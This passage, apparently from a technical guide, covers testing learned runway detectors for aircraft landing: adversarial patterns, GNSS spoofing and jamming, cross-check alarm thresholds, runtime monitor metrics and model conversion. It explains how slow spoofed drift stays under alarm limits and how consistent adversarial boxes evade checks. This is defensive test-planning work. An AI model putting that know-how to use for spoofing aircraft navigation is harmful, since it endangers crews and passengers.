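In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested a neural network that a drone uses to track a person by camera and follow at a distance. They attacked it with a pattern printed on an umbrella, so this is an adversarial test rather than sensor spoofing, but the consequences for the control system are similar. The drone judges distance by the size of the box the network draws around the person. When the pattern makes the network draw a smaller box, the drone flies closer to restore the size. A pattern designed with full knowledge of the network drew their research drone dangerously close in every trial. The attack also worked on three commercial drones whose software they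 could not inspect, and led to capture or collision.

The same thing could happen to a runway detector. If it consistently marks the runway 10% too narrow, the calculated distance is 11% too long in every frame, with no flicker or jumps, and a system that uses that distance to decide when to level off will do so late. Xie and colleagues kept the false boxes consistent in space and time because existing checks could already detect inconsistent attacks. A consistency check tested only on older, less consistent attacks can therefore appear much more effective than it is.

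No published test appears to feed false satellite or ILS signals to an aircraft landing system built around a learned runway detector. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 tests methods for checking the detector's output, mainly against the detector's own mistakes.

### When the monitor relies on the false position

Dario and colleagues give their runway detector a monitor that checks whether the aircraft is inside the landing cone, and assume that a GPS-like sensor supplies the position. They note that the monitor cannot detect fog, blur or noise, because these leave the position data unchanged. Spoofing, by contrast, changes the position data but not the image.

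When an aircraft is 3,000 metres from the aiming point and on the correct glide path, the cone reaches 4 degrees, or 210 metres, to each side.

| True offset from centreline | Reported offset | Monitor's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | Accept | Accept |
| 0 m | 250 m (4.8°) | Reject | Accept |
| 300 m (5.7°) | 0 m | Accept | Reject |
| 0 m | 150 m (2.9°) | Accept | Accept the image, but the position is false |

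In the second row, the monitor rejects a good image, and the crew loses the vision system just when the satellite position is wrong. In the third, it accepts an image from outside the operational design domain (ODD). In the last row, the monitor misses the error at first, but a fixed 150-metre shift amounts to more than 4 degrees once the aircraft is closer than about 2,150 metres, and the monitor then starts to reject good images.

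The outcome in the third row is much worse if there is a parallel runway 300 metres to the side. Suppose the crew has selected runway A, but a false satellite position has led the aircraft to line up with runway B, which is the same size. The satellite receiver reports that the aircraft is on A's centreline, so the monitor accepts the image. The detector correctly marks the corners of the runway straight ahead, which is B, but the software looks up the ground coordinates of A's corners. PnP combines B's image with A's coordinates and places the aircraft on A's centreline. The camera and satellite positions match exactly, and both are wrong by 300 metres.

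This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats parts that the safety assessment treats as independent. It undermines calculations like the earlier one, which set a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ undetected wrong positions per landing and relied on a monitor that missed one in 100. If one approach in 100,000 encountered such a false position, and the crew overlooked one in ten, the undetected rate would be 10⁻⁶ per landing, five times the limit, however well the network performed.

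Jamming exposes the same dependence more simply, because without a position the monitor cannot confirm that the aircraft is in the cone. If it then rejects every image, the backup for satellite navigation stops working whenever satellite navigation does. EASA's general advice to operators is to make sure, before flying into an affected area, that a system standing in for a failed one does not itself rely on satellites.

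An inertial system, which tracks position from measured accelerations and rotations, could replace satellite positioning, but a typical airliner unit drifts by about one nautical mile an hour when nothing corrects it. After seven minutes the drift exceeds the 210 metres that the cone allows at 3,000 metres, and after the 30 minutes that some receivers need to recover, it is over 900 metres. Radio beacons on the ground can correct the drift. The developer also has to find out whether satellites were correcting the inertial position before the interference became obvious, because an inertial system corrected with a false position will keep the error.

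### Testing the cross-checks

Some checks use only the camera. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check from satellite receivers, which compare signals from more satellites than they need to calculate a position. The network locates points on the runway in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each one. Software then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation, projects the known runway back into the image, and rejects the result if the projected points are too far from the detected ones. Four runway corners provide eight image coordinates, and calculating position and orientation requires six, which leaves two for detecting faults.

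A single misplaced corner usually distorts the runway's shape enough to fail this check. A fault still passes if it moves all the corners to where they would appear from some other aircraft position, as when one parallel runway is mistaken for another. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the possible undetected error has no upper limit without assumptions about which faults can occur, and derives a finite limit for a list of specific faults.

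Bruvik and colleagues also supply useful terms for a pass criterion. The "alert limit" is the largest safe error. The "protection level" is a calculated bound that the true error should exceed only with a specified small probability, even when a fault has gone undetected. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the system must declare itself unavailable. "Hazardous misleading information" means that the error is beyond the alert limit and no alarm has sounded. A spoofing test should count these events.

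Comparing the camera with the satellites covers more faults, but the way the comparison works matters a great deal. Many systems compare each new satellite reading with their own running estimate, which earlier satellite readings have already influenced. Suppose that every second the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the new reading, and an alarm sounds if the reading and the estimate differ by more than 10 metres. A false signal drifts sideways at half a metre per second:

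| Time | Error in satellite reading | Gap the alarm sees | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 5 m | 3.3 m | 2.1 m |
| 20 s | 10 m | 4.4 m | 6.0 m |
| 40 s | 20 m | 4.9 m | 15.6 m |
| 80 s | 40 m | 5.0 m | 35.5 m |

The gap settles at the drift rate divided by the correction factor, 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 metres, which is below the 10-metre alarm limit. In this system, no drift slower than 1 metre per second will trigger the alarm, however large the total error grows. By the end of an 80-second approach, the estimate is well outside the runway's edge. A direct comparison with an accurate camera position would trigger the alarm after 20 seconds.

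*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) found that a learned drone navigation system remained vulnerable to spoofing even when the false signal had to stay within the limits accepted by the autopilot's own spoofing detector.

Comparing movements instead of positions has the same weakness. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes checking whether a car's manoeuvre, as implied by the satellite data, matches the camera images. This would catch crude spoofing, such as a case El Mostrador describes near the Russian border. A British military aircraft suddenly broadcast a position 300 kilometres away and a speed of 11 kilometres an hour. But the check would probably miss a sideways drift of half a metre per second in an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second.

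Lowering the alarm threshold detects drift sooner but causes more false alarms. If the camera's sideways error has a standard deviation of 4 metres and the satellite position's has one of 2 metres, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 4.5 metres. With one comparison a second and a 10-metre threshold, chance alone would trigger an alarm in about 87% of 80-second approaches. A 20-metre threshold reduces that to about one approach in 1,600, but the aircraft could then drift almost to the runway's edge without warning. Averaging over several seconds reduces random errors but delays the alarm. These rates hold only if errors are independent from one second to the next, which camera errors often are not, so the tester has to measure the false-alarm rate on real approaches.

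The test programme should therefore sweep the drift rate, as filter tests sweep visibility, and look for the rate that does the most damage before an alarm. With the 10-metre limit used earlier for lateral error, a set of cases and pass criteria might look like this:

| Case | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| No false signal | False alarms stay below a rate fixed in advance |
| Sudden jump in satellite position | Warning within two seconds |
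| Drifts from very slow to fast | At no rate does the true lateral error exceed 10 m for more than two seconds without a warning |
| False position already present when the approach begins | Same limit as for drifts |
| Drift while haze hides the runway | Warning, or the system declares itself unavailable, before the error reaches 10 m |
| Camera wrong, satellites correct | The system stops using the camera, or stops guiding |
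| Camera and satellites wrong by the same amount | An independent source reveals the error, or the safety assessment lists the case as uncovered |

The true error in these criteria has to come from the simulator or, on a test range, from a tracking system that the false signal cannot affect. Measuring the error against the aircraft's own fused position would make every slow drift look harmless.

The sixth case tests whether the system can tell which sensor is at fault. Comparing two sources can reveal a disagreement, but the system needs a third, such as the ILS or a ground beacon, to identify the faulty one. A design without a third source can still pass by stopping guidance and alerting the crew, provided the crew has another way to land.

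*Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA lacks tools to detect spoofing as it happens and can investigate only after someone reports it. Because the crew may get no help from the ground, a test plan should assume that nobody warns them before the approach, and measure how long the pilots take to recognise a false position from their instruments.

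## Testing the runtime monitor

A runway detector that fails a stress test may still be usable if another component catches its wrong outputs before anyone acts on them. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, show how much a warning is worth for a system that spots other aircraft. They rate the same failure with and without one, when another aircraft is on a collision course:

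| Failure | System that advises a pilot | System that flies unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic detection is lost and the system reports it | Minor | Hazardous |
| Traffic detection is lost without warning | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

For large aeroplanes, the permitted rate is usually 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for a hazardous failure and 10⁻³ for a minor one, so a reliable warning lets the advisory system fail 10,000 times as often. A warning lets the unsupervised system fail only 100 times as often, because no pilot is there to watch for traffic. The "minor" rating assumes that pilots keep watching for traffic themselves, but a crew used to a good system may stop doing so.

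A developer can claim this benefit only if the monitor catches the failures, so testers have to measure how many wrong outputs it catches and how many correct ones it rejects.

### What each monitor checks

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they observe, and they gave their runway detector one of each kind. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, an OOD monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values or output for signs of error. The ODD and OOD monitors run before the detector and the model-scope monitor runs after it. The system discards the image if any of them raises an alarm. EASA asks for similar provisions in Issue 02, where Objective EXP-05 covers inputs and EXP-06 and EXP-07 cover outputs.

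The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. For an aircraft 2,000 metres from the aiming point, 100 metres to the left and 60 metres up, the lateral angle is about 2.9 degrees, which is inside the 4-degree limit. The vertical angle is 1.7 degrees, below the cone's 2.2-degree minimum, so the monitor rejects the image. Engineers can verify rules like these as they would any other software. However, the rules need the aircraft's true position, and a spoofed satellite signal can make the reported position wrong.

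For the OOD monitor, Dario and colleagues adapted a method from Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). A program reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

| Property | Calculation | What an odd value may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean grey level, divided by 255 | Under- or overexposure |
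| Saturation | Mean colour saturation, divided by 255 | Haze |
| Entropy | −Σ p(i)·log₂ p(i), divided by 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i | Low contrast |
| Edge amount | Share of pixels that reach at least 25 after an edge filter | Blur or noise |

An image that uses all 256 grey levels equally has an entropy of 1. If haze squeezes the same image into 64 levels, its entropy falls to 0.75.

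Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the distribution of each property over the training images and set limits at its extremes, for example where only 1% of the images lie beyond. The monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its limits. If the limits cut off 1% at both ends of all four properties, the monitor would reject at most 8% of the training images. It rejected 19% of the unaltered test images, so if the limits were like these, the 79 test runways must look rather different from the 22 in the training set.

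The model-scope monitor uses box limits. *Outside the Box* (2019) introduced this method and found that it needs little computation and is effective at detecting unfamiliar kinds of object. Each detection produces a list of numbers in the last layer before the network's output. A program collects these lists from the training images, groups similar ones, and records the smallest and largest value of every number in each group. In operation, the monitor accepts a detection only if all its numbers lie within the limits of one group. For example, if the only group had limits of 2 to 5 for the first number and −1 to 0.5 for the second, the monitor would reject a detection that produced 3 and 0.9.

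The program should build the box only from correct detections. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that networks get some of their own training images wrong, and that the numbers from those images are often outliers that stretch the box. In their tests, leaving those images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with hardly any extra false alarms.

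### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for any monitor:

safety gain = Σ p(x) · [ S(x, with monitor) − S(x, without monitor) ]

residual hazard = Σ p(x) · [ S(x, perfect perception) − S(x, with monitor) ]

availability cost = Σ p(x) · [ M(x, without monitor) − M(x, with monitor) ]

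Here p(x) is how likely input x is to occur in operation, S is a score for safety after that input, and M is a score for how well the mission goes.

Those scores are hard to calculate for a real aircraft, so Dario and colleagues simply count images:

safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / all images

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / all images

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / all images

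Suppose a detector is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 250:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong | 120 | 80 |
| Detector right | 130 | 670 |

The safety gain is 12%, the residual hazard 8% and the availability cost 13%. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's own error rate, here 20%. Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of images rejected, here 25%.

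A monitor that discarded 25% of the images at random would also discard about 25% of the errors, for a safety gain of 5%, without being able to recognise an error. The monitor in the table catches more than twice as many errors.

Rejecting a correct output can make a landing less safe, for example if guidance disappears in fog just before touchdown. The general formula covers this danger because the true safety gain can be negative, but the simplified image count can never fall below zero.

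### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on the 2,212 unaltered images. The two right-hand columns follow from their figures by arithmetic:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
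| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard fell from 20.2% to 10.5%, a safety gain of 9.7 percentage points. The monitors rejected 40.8% of all images, and the detector was right on most of those (31.1% of all images). Rejecting the same number of images at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2 points, not far short of what the monitors achieved. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted.

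The model-scope monitor did the most to catch the detector's errors. The detector was wrong on 38% of the images this monitor rejected, nearly twice the average. It was wrong on 22.4% of the images the ODD monitor rejected and 21.5% of those the OOD monitor rejected, both barely above average. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two discarded another 13% of the images but did not change the error rate on accepted images.

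Dario and colleagues read the results more favourably. They argue that the monitors complement each other because their individual gains nearly add up when they are combined. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that flagged inputs independently at random would show the same pattern. They acknowledge that availability is too low for a safety-critical system, and they chose simple methods to illustrate the three categories, not to compete with the best available.

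Some of the errors in the table are also less dangerous than others. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct, so it missed about 480 runways and drew about 260 wrong boxes. Even if every wrong box was in an image with a missed runway, at least 220 images had no box at all. In those images the landing system gets no runway corners and can already detect that it has no position. Accepting or rejecting such an image therefore makes little difference to safety, yet the table counts it the same as an image with the runway marked in the wrong place.

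The earlier landing example assumed a monitor that misses one wrong position in 100. These three monitors together missed 52% of the wrong images. If a real system's monitor missed wrong positions at that rate, the vision system could produce at most one wrong position in about 260,000 approaches, instead of one in 5,000, for the same rate of undetected errors.

### Zero residual hazard by rejecting everything

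On the filtered images from the stress tests, the OOD monitor looks far better at first sight:

| Filter and level | Errors with no monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, small | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0 | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6% | 81.6% | 0 | 18.4% | 100% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 0 | 57.9% | 100% |
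| Fog, large | 29.3% | 28.1% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 94.7% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19.4% |

Under noise and defocus blur, the residual hazard is zero because the monitor rejected nearly every image, as the sum of safety gain and availability cost shows. A monitor that rejected every image regardless of its content would also have zero residual hazard. Rejection is the right response to the strongest noise, because the detector was wrong on four images in five. Under the weakest noise, however, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of them.

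Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a broken camera but harder to accept for haze, which many developers would want inside the ODD.

The result for medium-strength frosted blur is worrying. The filter nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, almost exactly the same share as without a filter. The blur rarely pushed the four properties past their limits, and the monitor missed about 85% of the errors.

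The model-scope monitor did worse under noise than rejecting images at random. At the medium noise level, it rejected 18.3% of the images and caught errors amounting to 3.7% of all images, while random rejection at the same rate would have caught 11%. This is probably because noise mostly makes the detector miss the runway altogether. The monitor uses the numbers behind each detected box, so it has nothing to check when there is no box.

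### An ODD monitor in flight

Torens and colleagues tested their monitors on a six-rotor drone that represented an air taxi. A neural detector searched images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing site, so that the drone could break off the landing if it found any. The tests used mannequins in place of people.

The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. It also restricted the drone to a marked-off part of the airfield at Cochstedt in Germany. This restriction helps control what appears in the images, because the background over the airfield is uniform, while grass, trees, streets, cars and houses come into view once the drone leaves it.

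The team flew twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images. Six flights broke the limits on purpose, for example at 80 metres, at 15 metres per second, or with the camera tilted 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand:

| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of people found) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

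The improvement is much larger than on the runway images, probably because these flights went far beyond the limits, while many of the LARD images outside the cone are only just outside it. It also depends on the flight plan. If only one of the twelve flights had left the ODD, instead of six, the figures for all flights would have been closer to those within the ODD. Torens and colleagues do not report how many correct detections the monitor would have discarded, so readers cannot calculate how much it would reduce availability.

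The detector missed 13% of the people even inside the ODD, and an ODD monitor accepts all of those images. Missing a person is the dangerous error here, because the aircraft would land. Torens and colleagues argue that a hovering aircraft can look many times, at up to 15 images a second. That helps only if the misses are independent, but a person who blends into the ground in one image will probably do so in the next.

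On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed about the same, but the edge amount never rose above 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the untaped flights within the ODD. Any limit between those values would have caught the fault every time. However, this was one severe blur at one airfield, and the frosted-blur results show that a milder one can go undetected.

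The monitors switched on a warning light and counted the images rejected in the last 30 seconds. They did not control the aircraft. The pilot, who could always see the picture, decided what to do. The monitors ran on the same computer as the detector, which the team acknowledges would not be acceptable for certification.

### How far image statistics can go

Cima and colleagues explain why a few image properties can miss a change that matters to the network. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, too many for a direct statistical comparison, so a program first has to reduce the image to a few numbers. If those numbers are unusual, so is the image, but an image can also be unusual when they are ordinary. For example, turning a runway photograph upside down does not change its brightness, saturation, entropy or edge amount.

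One improvement is to check the properties in combination. Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the properties normally vary together. Suppose bright training images usually have pale colours, with a correlation of −0.8 between brightness and saturation. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness and 1.5 below in saturation has a distance of 1.6, which is unremarkable. An image 1.5 above average in both has a distance of 4.7, although each property is within its own limits.

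The monitor can also calculate properties such as brightness separately for each part of the image, as Cima and colleagues recommend for traffic detection, because glare that hides a distant runway may barely change the overall brightness.

They also warn about automatic correction. Software that brightens a dark image brings its average brightness into the normal range without restoring the detail the camera failed to record, so a monitor that checks only the corrected image will accept it.

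A more powerful option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is OOD. The drawback is that engineers can no longer say what the numbers mean. Whatever the method, Cima and colleagues want the developer to estimate how often it fails to flag OOD images.

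### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Guérin and colleagues argue that a runtime monitor should detect the network's errors rather than unfamiliar images, because unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to whether the network gets an image wrong.

Part of their objection is that there is no clear point at which images become out-of-distribution (OOD). When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. If the images classified with 80% accuracy count as OOD, a perfect OOD monitor would reject them all, discarding four correct answers for every wrong one.

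They also simulated a perfect OOD monitor, which was easy because they knew which images they had added to the familiar set. They used two networks and 27 sets of added images. Some sets contained objects for which the network had no label, so it was bound to get them all wrong. Even with these sets, the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the added images were altered or adversarial versions of familiar ones.

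An OOD monitor could miss a much larger share of the detector's errors in service than in a test set, because OOD images are rarer in service. Suppose 1% of the images are OOD, and the detector is wrong on all of them and on 20% of the rest. A perfect OOD monitor would then catch about 5% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six published monitors and found that they ranked differently at detecting OOD images than at detecting errors, so a developer who chooses by OOD score may pick the wrong monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, likewise judges monitors by the wrong outputs they reject.

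Their evidence comes from classifiers on very small images, but the runway results are consistent with it. On unaltered images, the OOD monitor was hardly better than chance.

The OOD monitor should still be kept. An error rate measured on test images applies only to inputs that resemble them, and Cima and colleagues treat OOD detection as the in-flight check for that resemblance. A model-scope monitor, which reads values from the same network that the unfamiliar image has disturbed, cannot replace the OOD monitor. In the noise tests, the model-scope monitor failed along with the detector. It is also hard to test on unforeseen conditions, because measuring its performance requires labelled examples of the network's errors under those conditions.

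Tests of an OOD monitor need to measure both the share of unfamiliar images it rejects and its effect on the perception model's error rate on the images it lets through. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images when testing for errors.

### Asking the network how sure it is

The simplest model-scope monitor rejects detections with low confidence scores, which the detector already reports. It works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of all detections with a score of 0.7 are correct. Cima and colleagues note that modern networks are often poorly calibrated and that developers can usually correct the scores afterwards.

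For position estimates, a useful uncertainty is a number of pixels. In their 2025 work on landing, Valentin and colleagues trained a network to output a standard deviation σ with each corner coordinate. During training, such a network is penalised by roughly this amount:

(error / σ)² / 2 + log σ

If the corner is 2 pixels off, the penalty is 7.3 for σ = 0.5, 1.2 for σ = 2, and 2.3 for σ = 10. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the size of the network's typical error, and it rises when σ is too small or too large.

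The network Valentin and colleagues used in their monitoring tests had an average error of 0.8 pixels on validation images and typically predicted a σ of about 1 pixel. Its predictions were slightly too confident, and the researchers suggest increasing each σ by about 20%.

That correction matters for their geometric check, the one adapted from satellite receivers, which adds up the errors left over after the position fit:

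s = Σ (leftover error / σ)²

With four corners, s exceeds 13.8 by chance in one image in 1,000. If the true errors are 20% larger than σ, it does so in about 8. At ten images a second, an 80-second approach would then have six or seven false alarms instead of about one.

Valentin and colleagues tested the check on a fault it is well suited to detect, simulating a network that places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The values of s were clearly separate from those of normal images. The check becomes weaker as the corner errors become more correlated.

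These results come from synthetic images, which Valentin and colleagues split at random into training and validation sets. Images of the same runway were therefore probably in both, and the uncertainties may be less accurate at a new airport. They warn that the network can be confidently wrong on OOD images, which is another reason to keep an OOD monitor in front of it. (Conformal prediction, a way of turning past errors into margins with a statistical guarantee, comes up with the inference from results.)

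### Reading the network's internal features

More recent monitors use more detail from inside the network than the box limits do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) broke the internal values of a runway network into 512 recurring patterns. Some respond to features such as threshold markings and runway edges, others to the look of a particular image source. A simple classifier checks whether enough of the useful patterns are present. It needed only 34 of them to reach an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one 96% of the time.

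AUROC overstates the performance of a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare. If the scores of good and bad images followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch only about 56% of the bad images at a threshold that rejected 1% of the good ones.

The bad images were also easy to classify because all four runway corners had been cropped out, so the classifier mainly had to detect that the runway was missing. The study did not test the harder distinction that a landing system needs, between runway corners the network has located correctly and ones it has marked wrongly.

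A network represents a runway 20 pixels wide differently from one that fills the picture, so a limit on internal features that gives 1% false alarms overall might give 5% at long range and almost none close in. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) compare each detected box only with familiar boxes of similar size, which bounds the false-alarm rate at every size. They tested the method on unknown objects in everyday and driving photographs, so it is not yet known how well it would catch misplaced runways.

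### Whether a monitor can excuse a weak model

Some engineers would accept an unproven network as long as a simple, trusted monitor can switch to a simple, trusted backup. A US standard for drones, ASTM F3269, describes this arrangement, and Torens and colleagues see it as a way to meet EASA's objectives on reducing risk. Cima and colleagues accept the arrangement in some cases but reject it as a general substitute for assurance of the network.

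They object that a taxiing aircraft can stop, but stopping on an active runway may be the most dangerous thing it could do, and a landing aircraft cannot stop at all. Recognising a wrong output can also be as hard as producing a right one, in which case the developer might do better to put the effort into the network. Even with a perfect monitor, a system built on a poor network would often be unavailable. They would therefore assign a high assurance level to the network, its OOD monitor and the software that smooths its output as one unit, and would not lower that level because of a surrounding safety net.

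This argument is convincing for landing in fog, where the crew has little backup. It is much weaker in clear weather, because a pilot who can see the runway is a good backup.

The switching also needs tests. Torens and colleagues ask whether a network may be used again after the monitor has shut it out, and warn against rapid switching back and forth. An aircraft that rolls between 9 and 11 degrees in turbulence would repeatedly cross the 10-degree limit. Requiring the roll to fall below 8 degrees before guidance returns would prevent this rapid switching but lengthen the gaps in guidance.

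Counts of single images cannot show such effects, because they treat scattered rejections like the same number in one unbroken block.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a test that runs the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. The tester counts the accidents the monitor prevented and the missions it interrupted unnecessarily. Researchers have done this for a taxiing aircraft. For a landing system, the equivalent counts are of approaches that end outside the position limits without a warning, and of good approaches that the monitor forces the crew to abandon.

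## Repeating the tests on flight hardware and in flight

The tests described so far mostly run the trained model on a development computer, so developers have to repeat them on the inference model that the aircraft carries. Airbus (2026) notes that aircraft hardware strictly limits computing and power, so developers have a strong reason to simplify the model's arithmetic.

### How conversion changes the outputs

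A trained network normally calculates with 32-bit numbers. To save time and power, a converter may replace them with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. It runs some calibration images through the network, notes the range of values in each layer and divides that range into 255 steps. The converted network rounds each value to the nearest step and cuts off anything outside the range. If a layer's values never exceeded 6 on calibration images of clear approaches, but one reaches 9 in an image with a low sun, the converted network records it as 6. Conversion can therefore do more harm on unusual images than on ordinary ones, and a matching score on clean images does not show that the earlier stress-test results still apply.

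Switching to a new image library can also shift the picture, because libraries may define the centre of a pixel differently. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width can then shift the result by 1.5 original pixels, in the same direction in every frame. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, that is a constant 1.5-metre position error at 3 kilometres. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) suggests that some converted networks may contain wrongly scaled resizing.

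*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) compared converted networks with their originals image by image. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. An 8-bit version of ResNet 50, a common image classifier, changed 4.07% of the decisions on 7,854 images but lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy, because it corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. Two 8-bit versions made with the same tool but calibrated on different sets of 256 images disagreed on 3.44% of images.

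In Rane's tests, two compact classifiers lost between 2.6 and 84 points of accuracy in 8-bit form. Compact networks suit aircraft computers with limited capacity, so this result is a warning, although Rane did not test runway detectors. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) reports that moving a detector from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite reduced its mAP from 23.1% to 22.3%.

### Setting a tolerance and examining disagreements

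Developers can use the landing geometry to calculate how far the converted model's output may differ from the original's. Suppose the safety assessment allows a distance error of 100 metres at 3 kilometres, and the developer reserves a tenth of it for conversion. With a 3,000-pixel focal length and a 45-metre runway, a one-pixel error in the runway's width in the image changes the distance estimate by about 67 metres, so the two models' widths may differ by only 0.15 pixels. An 8-bit corner coordinate that spans a 640-pixel image moves in steps of 2.5 pixels, which is too coarse. Keeping the output layers in 32-bit form avoids this problem.

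The error rate needs a tolerance too. Rane treats accuracy as unchanged if the 95% interval for the change stays within one percentage point either way. Suppose two versions of a detector disagree on 100 of 2,212 test images, and each is right on 50 of those 100. The measured change is zero, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 points either way, so a test set of this size can only just meet Rane's criterion.

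The tester should look at all 100 images, including the 50 that the detector got right only after conversion, because its answers on those depend on rounding. If 40 of the 50 new errors are on approaches into a low sun, conversion has made the detector worse in that condition, even though its average performance is unchanged. The tester should also check whether the runtime monitor rejects the wrong outputs, and keep the images to test every later conversion.

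Rane also found a small test set that catches such changes early. Before any conversion, he picked the 200 images on which the original network's two leading answers were closest. Testing on these images caught all 40 image-classifier conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions. One 8-bit version changed the decision on 51 of the 200, compared with 10 of 200 random images. A similar set for runway detection would contain detections with scores near the confidence threshold and distant runways where a fraction of a pixel matters.

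The tester should then rerun the clean test set, the filter tests, the failures that the searches found and the saved attack images on the flight computer. The tester should also optimise new attacks, but rounding has no useful gradient, so a gradient attack run directly on an 8-bit model can stall and make the model look robust. One remedy is to optimise against the 32-bit model and try the resulting images on the converted one. The monitor needs checking too, because box limits recorded from the trained model's internal values may not fit the converted model.

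When a model fails a test, engineers commonly repair the original model even if conversion caused the problem, according to *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The repair produces a new model, so the whole test series has to start again. Changing the calibration images, or leaving one layer in 32-bit form, often takes less work to verify.

### Planning a flight campaign

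The rule of holding out whole airports also applies to flight tests, and developers can easily break it by collecting data at the test airports beforehand.

The plan should vary light and flight path, separately where possible. Late in the day, two approaches flown minutes apart to opposite ends of an east–west runway put the sun in front of the camera on one and behind it on the other. Repeating an approach at a steeper angle or offset to one side shows the effect of the path in almost the same light.

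The reference position must be considerably more accurate than the system under test, because independent errors add as squares:

measured error² = system error² + reference error²

If the camera-based position estimate and the reference both typically err by 10 metres, the measured error is about 14 metres. A reference that errs by 2 metres inflates the measured error by only 2%. Differential GPS, which uses a ground receiver at a known position to correct the satellite signal, can provide such a reference. At 70 metres per second, a 0.1-second mismatch between the camera and reference clocks also looks like a 7-metre error along the path. In simulation, *FalconWing* compared its camera-based controller with one that was given the true position, but it could not do so in the real arena because nothing there measured the aircraft's position.

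Engineers should record uncompressed images, time stamps and the output of every processing stage so they can replay a flight through later versions of the software. A 12-megapixel camera at six frames a second produces about 74 megabytes a second at one byte per pixel, or 6.6 gigabytes for a 90-second approach. Replay is open-loop, so it cannot show where a new version would have steered the aircraft.

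### The FAA–Daedalean flights of March 2021

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed public account of such a campaign, though it is now more than five years old. It describes a year of joint work between Daedalean and the FAA, including two flights in Florida that FAA staff observed.

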